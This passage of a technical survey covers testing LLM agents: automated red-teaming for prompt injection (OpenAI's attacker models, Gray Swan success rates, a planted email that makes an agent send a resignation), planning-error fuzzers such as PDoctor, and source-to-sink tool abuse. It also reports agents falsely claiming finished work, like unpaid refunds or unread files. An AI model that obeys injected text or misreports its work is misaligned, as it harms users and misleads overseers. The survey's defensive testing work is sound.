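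So far, Zhou and colleagues have published only two trial runs, both using the commercial service Promptfoo. A coding agent kept a credential secret through ten messages, and an office assistant revealed a confidential memo on the fifth message. In both runs, the attacker wrote to the agent directly, so neither tested indirect injection. GreyZone currently supports four tools, and *VeriGrey* is not one of them. Roychoudhury worked on both *VeriGrey* and GreyZone, so another group would need to confirm even a good result for *VeriGrey* on GreyZone.

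## Injection tests that developers report for current models

The academic fuzzers mostly attacked models that are now several generations old. For the strongest models of late 2026, most figures on prompt injection come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with a new model. Developers also automate the search for attacks, with much more computing power than a university group and access to their own models' reasoning.

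### A trained attacker in place of a seed pool

OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has an agent that reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a language model that the company trained with reinforcement learning to attack this agent. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, receives a reward when one succeeds, and gradually becomes more likely to do what earned the reward.

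Each attack takes several steps:

1. The attacker model writes a candidate text for a given goal, such as making the agent send an email.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent as if it had encountered that text, and returns the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the text in light of that record and tries again, several times over.
4. It commits to a final version, and the outcome feeds into its training.

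A fuzzer also generates a text, runs the agent, scores the result and refines the text. *VeriGrey* passes the trace to its mutator, much as in step 3. But *VeriGrey* and AgentVigil store what they learn in a pool of seeds, and the model that rewrites the seeds doesn't change during a campaign. OpenAI's attacker stores what it learns in its own weights, so it can apply a lesson from one task to a completely different one without a seed. The drawback is that a developer can't read the weights to see which tricks work, as they could with a seed pool.

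OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning partly because serious attacks take many steps and their success or failure is clear only at the end. OpenAI reported that the attacker could steer the agent through harmful workflows of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI gave no success rate for this attacker.

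*GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker, which OpenAI trained alongside a varied group of defender models. Training rewards GPT-Red for causing a genuine failure, and rewards the defenders for both resisting the attack and completing the original task. Without the task requirement, the defenders could do well by ignoring everything they read. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. The reward for new tool sequences in *VeriGrey* has a similar purpose.

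Every training scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email, and what counts as success. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), explains that no single grader covers every goal because an injection can aim at anything the user didn't want.

To test GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios, OpenAI recreated a public injection competition in-house and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI does not say how many attempts either side had, so GPT-Red may have done better partly because it made more attempts. GPT-Red also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it achieved all three of its goals on the real machine, including cutting the price of an expensive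 item to $0.50.

Google DeepMind also automates its attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company continuously tests successive versions of Gemini with a set of adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. Google (2025) reports that training on adversarial data significantly improved Gemini 2.5's resistance, but it still added protections outside the model, such as classifiers that look for injected instructions, removal of suspicious links, and requests for user confirmation.

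### Rates for the models of late 2026

System cards report two main kinds of test. In one, the developer uses its own attacker. In the other, the attacks come from Gray Swan, a security company that holds public competitions to break AI models and turns the successful attacks into benchmarks.

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the figure for GPT-6 Sol comes from Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). For OpenAI's own tests, both sources give the share of attacks that the model resisted, so the table subtracts those shares from 100% to show the share that succeeded. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 appear in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The figure for Google's Gemini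 4 Argon comes from Gray Swan's tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Attacks and setting | Who tested | What the rate counts | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red's indirect attacks | OpenAI | Single attacks | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | OpenAI | Single attacks | 2.87% |
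| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 competition attacks on coding, computer use and tool use, with safeguards on | Gray Swan with OpenAI | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Competition attacks | Gray Swan, reported by Anthropic | One attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Competition attacks | Gray Swan, reported by Anthropic | At least one success in 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent in 129 scenarios | Anthropic | All scenarios | 0% |
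| Gemini 4 Argon | Competition attacks | Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 attempts | 2.3% |

No outsider appears to have checked the three results that OpenAI and Anthropic obtained by themselves.

Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic reports in the model's *System Card* (2026) that, without the extra safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Opus 5's rates are therefore probably a fair guide to Opus 5.5's. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer flagship models, all within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

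The rates in the table aren't directly comparable, even where the attacks come from the same company. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, has a Gray Swan rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's. The most likely explanation is that the two comparisons used different attacks, since OpenAI's set drew on competitions from the first quarter of 2026 and from April. If Opus 5's rate rose in the same proportion on OpenAI's set, it would be 2.7%, still well below Astra's 8.5%.

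Attack success rates can differ much more between settings than between models. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment with no safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical desktop with extended reasoning, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

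Safeguards made more of a difference in the browser. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that they cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. With safeguards on and extended reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments. If Opus 5's zero rate was also measured with safeguards on, it is a smaller advance over Opus 4.8 than The Decoder's headline suggests.

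Browser rates from different years are also hard to compare. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment, and 8.0% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards. In the later test, the rate was 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6, which came between the two Opus models. Anthropic had probably made the attacks harder by then, so the higher rate doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is more vulnerable than Opus 4.5.

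### Training on the attacks that the search finds

When a conventional fuzzer finds a file that crashes a program, a programmer fixes the fault and keeps the file as a regression test, which later versions must pass. Developers can't fix one sentence's effect on a language model in the same way. Instead, they train the model on the attack, rewarding it for ignoring the planted text and completing the user's task.

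OpenAI retrained the Atlas agent, prioritizing attacks that still worked against the current version, and released the retrained version to all users. It also used the traces to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. Since GPT-5.3, it has trained each production model with increasingly strong predecessors of GPT-Red as attackers. GPT-Red itself supplied attacks for GPT-5.6.

OpenAI also keeps old attacks for comparison. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct injection that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Fixed tests like this become less useful as models improve, and OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests from its system cards because recent models pass them almost every time.

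A model trained on previously found attacks may learn to recognise one attacker's style without learning the general rule that it should not obey instructions in tool results. It will then score very well on a test supplied by the same attacker, even though another attacker with a different style may still succeed.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests on Astra included attackers that had been kept out of its training. One of them wrote half of the fixed prompts, and Astra still refused most of them. Others held longer conversations, and Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. But OpenAI does not report separate indirect injection results for attackers kept out of training, so the 0.21% figure may partly reflect familiarity with GPT-Red.

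Gray Swan's attacks are a partial check because people outside OpenAI wrote them, and the results for GPT-5.6 Sol support the objection. GPT-Red could break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5, and training on its attacks made GPT-5.6 highly resistant to them. But the success rate of Gray Swan's attacks within 15 attempts fell only from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The three versions of GPT-5.6 also rank differently on the two tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives their rates on OpenAI's indirect attacks as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which makes Sol the weakest of the three. On Gray Swan's attacks, Sol was the most robust.

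The results for Astra are more encouraging. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the success rate of OpenAI's own attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18, and that of Gray Swan's attacks fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three. Some of the resistance therefore seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks, though much less than OpenAI's own test would suggest. The factors are only roughly comparable, because one rate counts single attacks and the other counts any success in 15 attempts. Astra also had its safeguards on in the Gray Swan test, which may explain some of the improvement.

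A model could also become harder to attack by doing less, like the agent with the detector in *VeriGrey*'s tests. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for this and reports no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals, though this finding also comes only from OpenAI.

### Competitions, a government institute and independent researchers

In December 2026, Gray Swan began publishing results for many developers' models in one place, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The company keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest injection rate within 15 attacks, at 2.3%, followed by the newer Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5%. Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest rate, at 94.3%.

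Gray Swan (2026) funds these public tests itself and controls what it publishes, but it also runs private evaluations for AI developers. This is a possible conflict of interest, which the company has a published policy for handling. It did publish the poor Nemotron result even though Nvidia had helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks. A more practical concern is that so many of the outside figures come from Gray Swan. If its competitions attract a particular style of attack, every rate based on them will share that bias.

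Unlike GPT-Red's attacks, the competition attacks also could not have been adapted to Astra, because OpenAI's Gray Swan set dates from April 2026 or earlier and Astra came out in September. AgentVigil's prompts lost most of their effectiveness when Wang and colleagues moved them from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the competition attacks may have lost effectiveness on Astra in a similar way. An attacker who could practise on Astra would probably succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

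A model can score near zero on an older injection benchmark and still have a real weakness elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute worked with Gray Swan on one older benchmark, which has 19 scenarios. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, single attempts on that model succeeded 0.1% of the time, and the rate was still close to zero after 100 attempts. In Anthropic's browser test, without safeguards, 5.9% of attempts on the same model succeeded.

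LivePI, an outside benchmark, gave higher rates for models from earlier in 2026. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026) lists five of them, from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the five is a current flagship. The page is a leaderboard with little detail on method, so it is best used to find the original test.

A developer can also pay an outside firm to run a test, as Anthropic did for a mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which an automatic check replaces most requests for the user's permission. Heaton (2026) recounts in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that the firm ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and the attacks failed in all 720 runs. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, then built a targeted attack that worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries.

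The two results are compatible because the firm measured how often a fixed set of attacks worked, while Rehberger looked for a single attack that would work. His attack didn't tell the model to do anything harmful, so by the definitions used here it is closer to tool abuse than to prompt injection. Repeating the same 72 scenarios more times would probably not have uncovered it, but a fuzzer might have if its oracle had checked which programs the agent ran.

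## Testing for planning hallucination with generated tasks

When testing for prompt injection, the tester writes the attacker's goal, so the oracle only has to check whether the agent achieved it. In a planning hallucination, the agent's own plan rests on something false or breaks the task's constraints, so there is no attacker's goal to check. The program doesn't crash, and the final reply may look normal. To detect a planning hallucination automatically, the tester has to know beforehand what conditions a correct plan must satisfy.

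How much the tester has to know depends on the kind of error.

| Error | Example from the office assistant | What a program needs to detect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong order | It mails the total before it reads the last invoice | Rules about which call must come before which |
| Missing step | It never searches the shared drive | A list of the required calls |
| Invented tool or argument | It calls a tool that doesn't exist, or opens a file that nobody mentioned | The tool list and everything the agent had read |
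| Unfinished step treated as done | It tells the user that the mail has gone out, but `send_mail` had failed | The trace or the outbox, and a reading of the agent's reply |

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) adds perception hallucination, where the agent plans and calls its tools correctly but misreads the result. For example, an assistant whose script prints 2310 might send the accountant a total of €2,130.

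An invented tool is the easiest error to detect, because the harness can check each tool name the agent uses against the list of available tools. Wrong order and missing steps are harder to detect, because an ordinary request doesn't come with rules about which steps are required and in what order. PDoctor, a testing tool from April 2024, solves this by generating the rules first and then the request.

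### How PDoctor generates and checks a task

In *Testing and Understanding Erroneous Planning in LLM Agents through Synthesized User Inputs*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2024) start from the standard definition of planning. A planning problem has a set of possible states, a set of actions, a starting state s₀ and a goal state s_g. A function f gives the state that results from taking an action in a given state. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁ to aₙ that leads from the start to the goal:

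f( … f( f(s₀, a₁), a₂ ) … , aₙ ) = s_g

For an agent, each action is a tool call. The agent reaches the goal state when it has done everything in the user's request without breaking any of the request's constraints. PDoctor greatly simplifies this by using tasks that each take exactly one tool call and cannot run at the same time. In the basic version, constraints only govern the order of tasks.

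PDoctor generates sentences from a small formal language. Every sentence pattern has a fixed meaning, so "A comes before B" and "B happens after A" both produce the constraint A < B. The language has 340 ways to expand a sentence, before counting the choice of tasks, and each slot for a verb or connecting word has about seven alternatives. The tasks are everyday activities from 50 jobs, which a language model listed in advance.

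1. PDoctor generates a random sentence and derives its constraints.
2. It adds them to the constraints from earlier sentences and passes the whole set to Z3, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions.
3. If at least one order of the tasks satisfies everything, PDoctor keeps the sentence. Otherwise it discards the sentence and tries another.
4. It turns the finished pattern into plain English and creates a mock tool for each task.
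5. The agent works on the request. Each mock tool writes its own ID to a log file and replies that the task is done.
6. PDoctor reads the order of the calls from the log and checks it against every constraint.

Suppose the office assistant has to update the calendar (A), book a meeting room (B), order supplies (C) and file the receipts (D). The request says that booking the room comes after updating the calendar (A < B), and that filing the receipts comes after both booking the room (B < D) and ordering supplies (C < D). If the next random sentence required filing the receipts before updating the calendar (D < A), the constraints would form a cycle (A < B < D < A). Z3 would find no valid order, and PDoctor would drop that sentence.

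Four tasks can be ordered in 4! = 24 ways. D has to come last, because B and C must come before it and A must come before B. A comes before B in half of the six possible orders of the other three tasks, so the valid orders are ABCD, ACBD and CABD. An agent that chose its order at random would therefore pass 3/24 = 12.5% of the time.

If the log shows the order C, A, D, B, the positions are C = 1, A = 2, D = 3 and B = 4. The constraints A < B and C < D hold, but B < D does not, since 4 is greater than 3. PDoctor records an error, and the tester can see which part of the request the agent broke. The check does not use the agent's closing message, so the agent cannot pass by claiming to have followed the instructions.

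Ji and colleagues tested a simpler method, in which GPT-4 writes the request from the constraints. They ran it ten times for each number of tasks. Every request matched its constraints with two or three tasks, but only 80% did with four, and none did with five. A tester who used the mismatched requests would blame agents that had followed their instructions correctly.

### Results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

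Ji and colleagues tested three agent frameworks. ReAct uses a few examples to show the model how to write its reasoning and tool calls as text. OpenAI Tools uses a model OpenAI trained to produce structured tool calls. OpenAI Assistant does the same but gives the developer fewer settings. They ran each framework for an hour with each model, on requests with three to five tasks.

| Framework | Erroneous plans with GPT-3.5 | Erroneous plans with GPT-4 |
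| --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | 61.6% of 843 | 29.4% of 160 |
| OpenAI Tools | 54.4% of 1,168 | 22.2% of 144 |
| OpenAI Assistant | 54.7% of 327 | 36.0% of 111 |

These rates are for the 2023 versions of both models, so they are out of date. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of framework. With so few runs, the seven-point gap between ReAct and OpenAI Tools on GPT-4 could be due to chance. PDoctor took about 0.07 seconds to generate a request, while the slowest agent took 32 seconds to process one.

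A second experiment gave each agent 1,600 requests with two to nine tasks. Ji and colleagues considered an agent to have reached its limit when its success rate fell below 20%. The GPT-3.5 agents reached their limit at four tasks and the GPT-4 agents at eight. However, a 20% success rate represents different levels of skill at these two limits. With four tasks and the constraints of the example above, it is barely better than choosing a random order, while with eight tasks and only one valid order, a random agent would pass once in 40,320 tries.

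Nearly all the errors within these limits were violations of the required order, which made up 91% of errors for ReAct with GPT-3.5 and at least 98% for the other five agents. ReAct with GPT-3.5 left out tasks in 8% of its errors, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the length of ReAct's prompt.

The test's design partly explains this pattern. The tools took no arguments, and the agent had to call every tool on its list exactly once, so it had few opportunities to invent anything. The results therefore don't show that wrong order is the most common planning error in ordinary use.

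### Locating the cause of an error

Because PDoctor knows what each request means, it can change the text without changing the right answer. After an error, it makes the following changes one after another and stops at the first run in which the agent succeeds:

1. It repeats the same request up to three times. If the agent succeeds, PDoctor attributes the error to chance.
2. It replaces words with synonyms, such as "occurs" for "happens". A success points to the wording.
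3. It replaces the tasks with those of another job. A success points to the topic.
4. It writes a new request from equivalent constraints. A success points to the sentence structure, and a failure to the constraints themselves.

Ji and colleagues analysed 100 errors from each of the six agents this way. Depending on the agent, the wording accounted for 28% to 50% of the errors, chance for 8% to 28%, the topic for 14% to 23%, the structure for 9% to 18%, and the constraints for 4% to 13%.

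The share of errors attributed to wording is probably too high. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of passing a certain request, however it is worded. All three repeats fail with probability 0.8³, or 51%. If PDoctor then tries five rewordings, at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. It would therefore attribute about a third of such errors to wording (0.51 × 0.67 = 0.34), although the wording had no effect. Running the original request as often as the rewordings would separate the effect of wording from chance.

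Chance still explained some errors where Ji and colleagues had set the temperature to 0, which is consistent with the later experiments on coding agents. OpenAI Assistant had no temperature setting, and chance explained a larger share of its errors (27% and 28%) than of the other frameworks' errors.

### Constraints that appear during the run

An agent often has to change its plan because of what a tool returns. An extended version of PDoctor tests this with time limits. Each mock tool takes a starting hour as its argument, and the agent learns how long the task took only after calling the tool.

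In one example, the agent must run a network diagnosis that starts at 10:00 or later, and then a speed test that ends by 15:00. The diagnosis takes two hours and the speed test takes one. The speed test must therefore start by 14:00 and the diagnosis by 12:00, but the agent can't work this out until it runs the tools. If it starts the diagnosis at 14:00, it learns at 16:00 that the plan has failed. It then has to ask permission to start again and choose an earlier hour. PDoctor adds each duration to the constraints and checks the complete set.

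This was much harder. All the GPT-3.5 agents fell below 20% success with three tasks, and ReAct with GPT-3.5 failed even with two. The GPT-4 agents reached their limit at five tasks instead of eight. With OpenAI Tools and OpenAI Assistant on GPT-4, wrong order still caused about two-thirds of the errors, and wrong arguments caused 27% and 34%, respectively. In one case, the agent scheduled a task for 8:00 even though the previous one had started at 10:00 and taken two hours. For ReAct with GPT-4, 64% of the errors were failures to call the tool correctly, which Ji and colleagues attribute to its text-based calls.

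### Plans with preconditions and impossible goals

Real actions also depend on the state of the world. An agent can't put a patient in a bed that is still dirty, even if the user said nothing about cleaning it first. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) uses 50 tasks in PDDL, a standard notation that lists what must be true before each action and what changes afterwards. The agent sees only an English description, which GPT-5 generated and the researchers checked by hand. A validator compares every action with the hidden PDDL model and ends the run if the agent tries something impossible.

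Each model was tested in two ways: writing out a complete plan, and acting step by step through tools, some of which only displayed the current state. Every model did worse when acting through tools, although this should never be harder, because an agent can always write the whole plan first and then carry it out. GPT-4o had the highest success rate in both tests, solving 77.5% of the solvable tasks by writing a plan and 40.0% by acting through tools.

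About two-thirds of the agents' runs on solvable tasks ended with an action whose preconditions did not hold. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. Adding a second model call to criticise each proposed action did not help, probably because the critic received the same history and couldn't inspect the state either.

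Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution. The models recognised this in only 32 of 360 runs (8.9%), and they wrongly declared a solvable task impossible in one of 1,440 runs. The four models belong to the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families and lack the training for long reasoning that later models have. Each configuration ran only once per task.

PDoctor can't measure this weakness because Z3 removes every impossible request. A tester could easily measure it by keeping some of those requests and counting a refusal as the correct answer.

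### Planning errors in newer models

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 4,209 cases. In the main test, the model writes a complete plan with all its tool calls. The table shows how often plans were correct and how often each kind of error occurred. One plan can contain several errors.

| Model | Correct plans | Broken constraint | Faulty logic or order | Missing part | Misused tool | Invented fact |
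| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 16.7% | 6.9% | 6.5% | 4.7% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 24.4% | 11.4% | 4.5% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 43.7% | 36.4% | 33.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5, missing parts fell by a factor of about 12 and faulty logic or order by a factor of about six. Broken constraints fell by a factor of only 2.7 and were the most common error in all four models.

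When Sun and colleagues added two to ten irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones, GPT-5's share of correct plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%. Irrelevant tools don't change the right answer, so a tester could add them to any generated task as a mutation.

Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused 78% of impossible tasks with contradictory constraints, but only 30% of those from which they had removed a necessary tool. In the separate PDDL tests, it recognised at most four of the ten impossible tasks in any configuration. Stated contradictions are evidently much easier for a model to detect than obstacles it has to infer. GPT-5 did better when a tool was missing, refusing 75% of those tasks, but it refused only 40% of tasks that lacked necessary information.

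The main weakness of this benchmark is its oracle, a language model that grades each plan. Sun and colleagues offer some evidence that the grades are useful. They had a judge diagnose the plans of three models, let the models revise them, and ran the original and revised plans in two simulated environments. The revised plans scored 3.4 to 5.5 points higher in one environment and 0.03 to 0.07 higher on a scale of 0 to 1 in the other. But the judge's grades and categories still don't prove that a plan is faulty, as a violated constraint would.

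### Invented tools

A tester can directly provoke a model into inventing tools by removing the tool that a question needs. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this with 296 tools and a question for each, such as what time it is in a particular village. In one version the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator. The correct response was to say that it couldn't answer.

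Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, hallucinated a tool in 34.8% of the cases where it had no tools. After reinforcement learning that required it to reason before each tool call, the rate rose to 90.2%. The same training without the reasoning step raised it only to 41.4%. Yin and colleagues conclude that invented tools are associated more with reasoning than with the training.

That conclusion needs some caution because the model that reasoned also learned more from its training, with a final reward of 0.45 compared with 0.28, so part of the difference may come from a stronger habit of using tools. The effect was also much smaller in the newer Qwen3-32B, where turning reasoning on raised the rate from 5.1% to 8.8% without tools and from 46.6% to 50.7% with an irrelevant tool. Yin and colleagues tested small open models and used a language model to judge the responses.

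In a deployed agent, a call to a nonexistent tool only produces an error message. A model that writes an invented result into its own text is more dangerous, because the harness has no call to reject.

### Unfinished steps reported as done

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 recorded runs of customer-service agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark that checks the final state of a database. The agents falsely claimed success in 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. For example, an airline agent tells the customer that a $686 refund has gone through, but the database contains no refund.

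The share was only 3% in the telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the state independently of the agent. This may explain the low rate, although Advani notes that establishing the cause would require more environments of this kind.

Advani also tested whether language models could detect the false claims. A score of 0.5 meant guessing, and 1 meant perfectly separating false successes from real ones. None of the five judge models scored above 0.65 with any of the prompts tried, even when given the full task specification. They tended to accept confident closing messages as true. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen.

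*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) has the most current figures. The researchers asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to decide whether a payment service was ready for release. All the tasks were feasible, and the files fitted into each model's context window. A program counted a file as read if a single line unique to it had appeared in a tool result, which is a very lenient standard.

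The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files.

| Model | Runs with every file read | Incomplete runs with a false claim | Incomplete runs that hid the gap by omission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0% |
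| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% |

Smyth and colleagues had also planted errors in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these errors, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

The program recorded exactly which files the agent opened, but a language model decided what each report claimed. Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios demanding enough to produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to agent work in general. They also developed the scenarios by trying them on Claude Opus, which may make the comparison unfair to Claude.

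A tester also cannot tell from the trace whether an agent has lost track of its work or is simply writing the kind of report that earned rewards in training. Smyth and colleagues deliberately do not assign a cause. The damage is the same in both cases if the agent's later steps depend on the supposedly finished review.

Of the four error types, missing steps and false reports of completion are the best documented in models from 2026. Broken constraints also remain common. How often a model invents tools seems to depend strongly on the model and on whether the right tool is available. Steps in the wrong order have become rarer in complete plans, but PDoctor and the PDDL study, which test order exactly, used older models.

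These rates can't be combined because each test counts something different. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) notes that the field lacks a unified benchmark. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to provide one in *MIRAGE-Bench*, which sorts hallucinated actions by whether they contradict the instructions, the agent's history or what it has observed. But their benchmark too relies on a language model as the judge.

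### Ordering puzzles and real work

PDoctor's requests don't look much like the ones people send to agents, since few users describe their day as a series of statements about which task precedes which. PDoctor also gives the agent one ready-made tool per task, which removes much of what makes planning difficult. Its ordering puzzles don't test whether an agent can discover what needs to be done, as the assistant in the invoice task had to when it learned from an email that two more invoices were on the shared drive.

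Random constraints can also conflict with common sense. If PDoctor used the invoice task, it might require the assistant to mail the total before adding up the amounts. It would then record an error if the assistant sensibly did the sum first. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work.

Such puzzles are useful because they have an exact oracle. A realistic request usually has many acceptable plans, so somebody has to judge whether a given plan is acceptable, and Advani's results show how badly a language model can do this. An error detected in an ordering puzzle is certain to be real, as long as the request states its constraints clearly and they don't conflict with common sense.

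This argument is right about complete plans, but puzzles are not the only tasks that allow exact checks. Tau2-bench checks a database, and Smyth and colleagues check which files the agent opened, both in fairly realistic tasks. But each check covers only one property. A database check misses an agent that reaches the right state by a forbidden route. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues that found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that an earlier version of Tau2-bench had counted as successes.

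A tester can combine the two approaches by generating the data instead of the request. For the office assistant, a program could place a random number of invoices in the inbox and on the drive, with random amounts, and leave the user's sentence unchanged. The program would know the correct total and where every invoice is. It could then check three rules on each trace:

- The assistant opened every invoice before it sent the mail.
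- Every amount in its script appears in a tool result.
- The total in the mail equals the sum of the planted amounts.

These rules don't describe a complete plan, so some bad plans would pass. But each rule is as exact as PDoctor's, and a real user might set the task. Ordering puzzles would still be useful as a quick first test. An agent that can't follow four clearly stated constraints is unlikely to cope with unstated ones, though passing the puzzles is only weak evidence that it would find the third invoice.

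### Fuzzing or property-based testing?

PDoctor fits property-based testing better than fuzzing. In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a tool generates valid inputs to find one that breaks it. PDoctor is a fuzzer in the broadest sense, because it generates many inputs and keeps those that cause errors. But Manès and colleagues require a fuzzer to use inputs outside the range the program expects, and Ji and colleagues deliberately limit PDoctor to valid requests.

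PDoctor also doesn't use the result of one request to choose the next. Miller's original fuzzer didn't either, so this doesn't settle whether PDoctor is a fuzzer, but it is the main practical difference from *VeriGrey* or AFL.

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) shows how feedback could help generated tests cover more cases. The tool simulates users who press a model to abandon its assigned role, such as a student who wants a tutor to hand over the complete solution. It keeps a grid of 64 combinations of user behaviour and rule, and directs new conversations to combinations it has rarely tried. It covered at least 89% of the combinations in every campaign, while a language model that freely invented difficult users without the grid covered 39% to 69% and found fewer kinds of violation. Like PDoctor, RoleFUZZER uses only plausible inputs, so despite its name it does not fit Manès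 and colleagues' definition of fuzzing. Unlike PDoctor, it uses a language model as its oracle.

PDoctor has an exact oracle but no feedback, which would be easy to add. A fuzzer could record which patterns of constraints it had tried, such as a long chain or several tasks that must all precede one other task. It could then generate more requests with the patterns that the agent sometimes gets wrong. Most of the GPT-4 agents' runs in the first experiment revealed no error, and each took between 22 and 32 seconds, so choosing better requests would save far more time than generating them faster.

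## Fuzzing for tool abuse by tracing text to dangerous operations

An agent can follow a sound plan and still do damage if one of its tools does something dangerous with the text it receives. Suppose a supplier emails the office assistant's user, saying that its invoices have a new format, and pastes a short conversion script into the message. The user asks for this week's total as usual.

1. The assistant calls `read_mail`, because the invoices arrive by mail.
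2. It copies the script into `run_script`, because it can't add up amounts that it can't read.
3. It calls `send_mail` and sends the accountant the total.

Each step makes sense for the task, but in step 2 a stranger's text runs as a program with the user's full rights.

This is a source-to-sink flaw, in which untrusted data reaches a dangerous operation. The source is the text that `read_mail` returns, and the sink is the line in `run_script` that executes its argument. In an ordinary program, a tester can mark the data at the source as untrusted and follow it from one variable to the next. In an agent, the path runs through the model, which writes new text, so the mark is lost. Fuzzers for these flaws therefore start at the sink, which a tester can find by reading the code, and search for text that reaches it.

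### Why a refusal by the model is not enough

The fault is in the operator's code, even though the model may well refuse to run the supplier's script, because `run_script` executes whatever it receives and relies on the model to stop anything harmful. If the model refuses 95% of the time, independently on each try, a supplier who sends one such email a week has a 93% chance of at least one success within a year.

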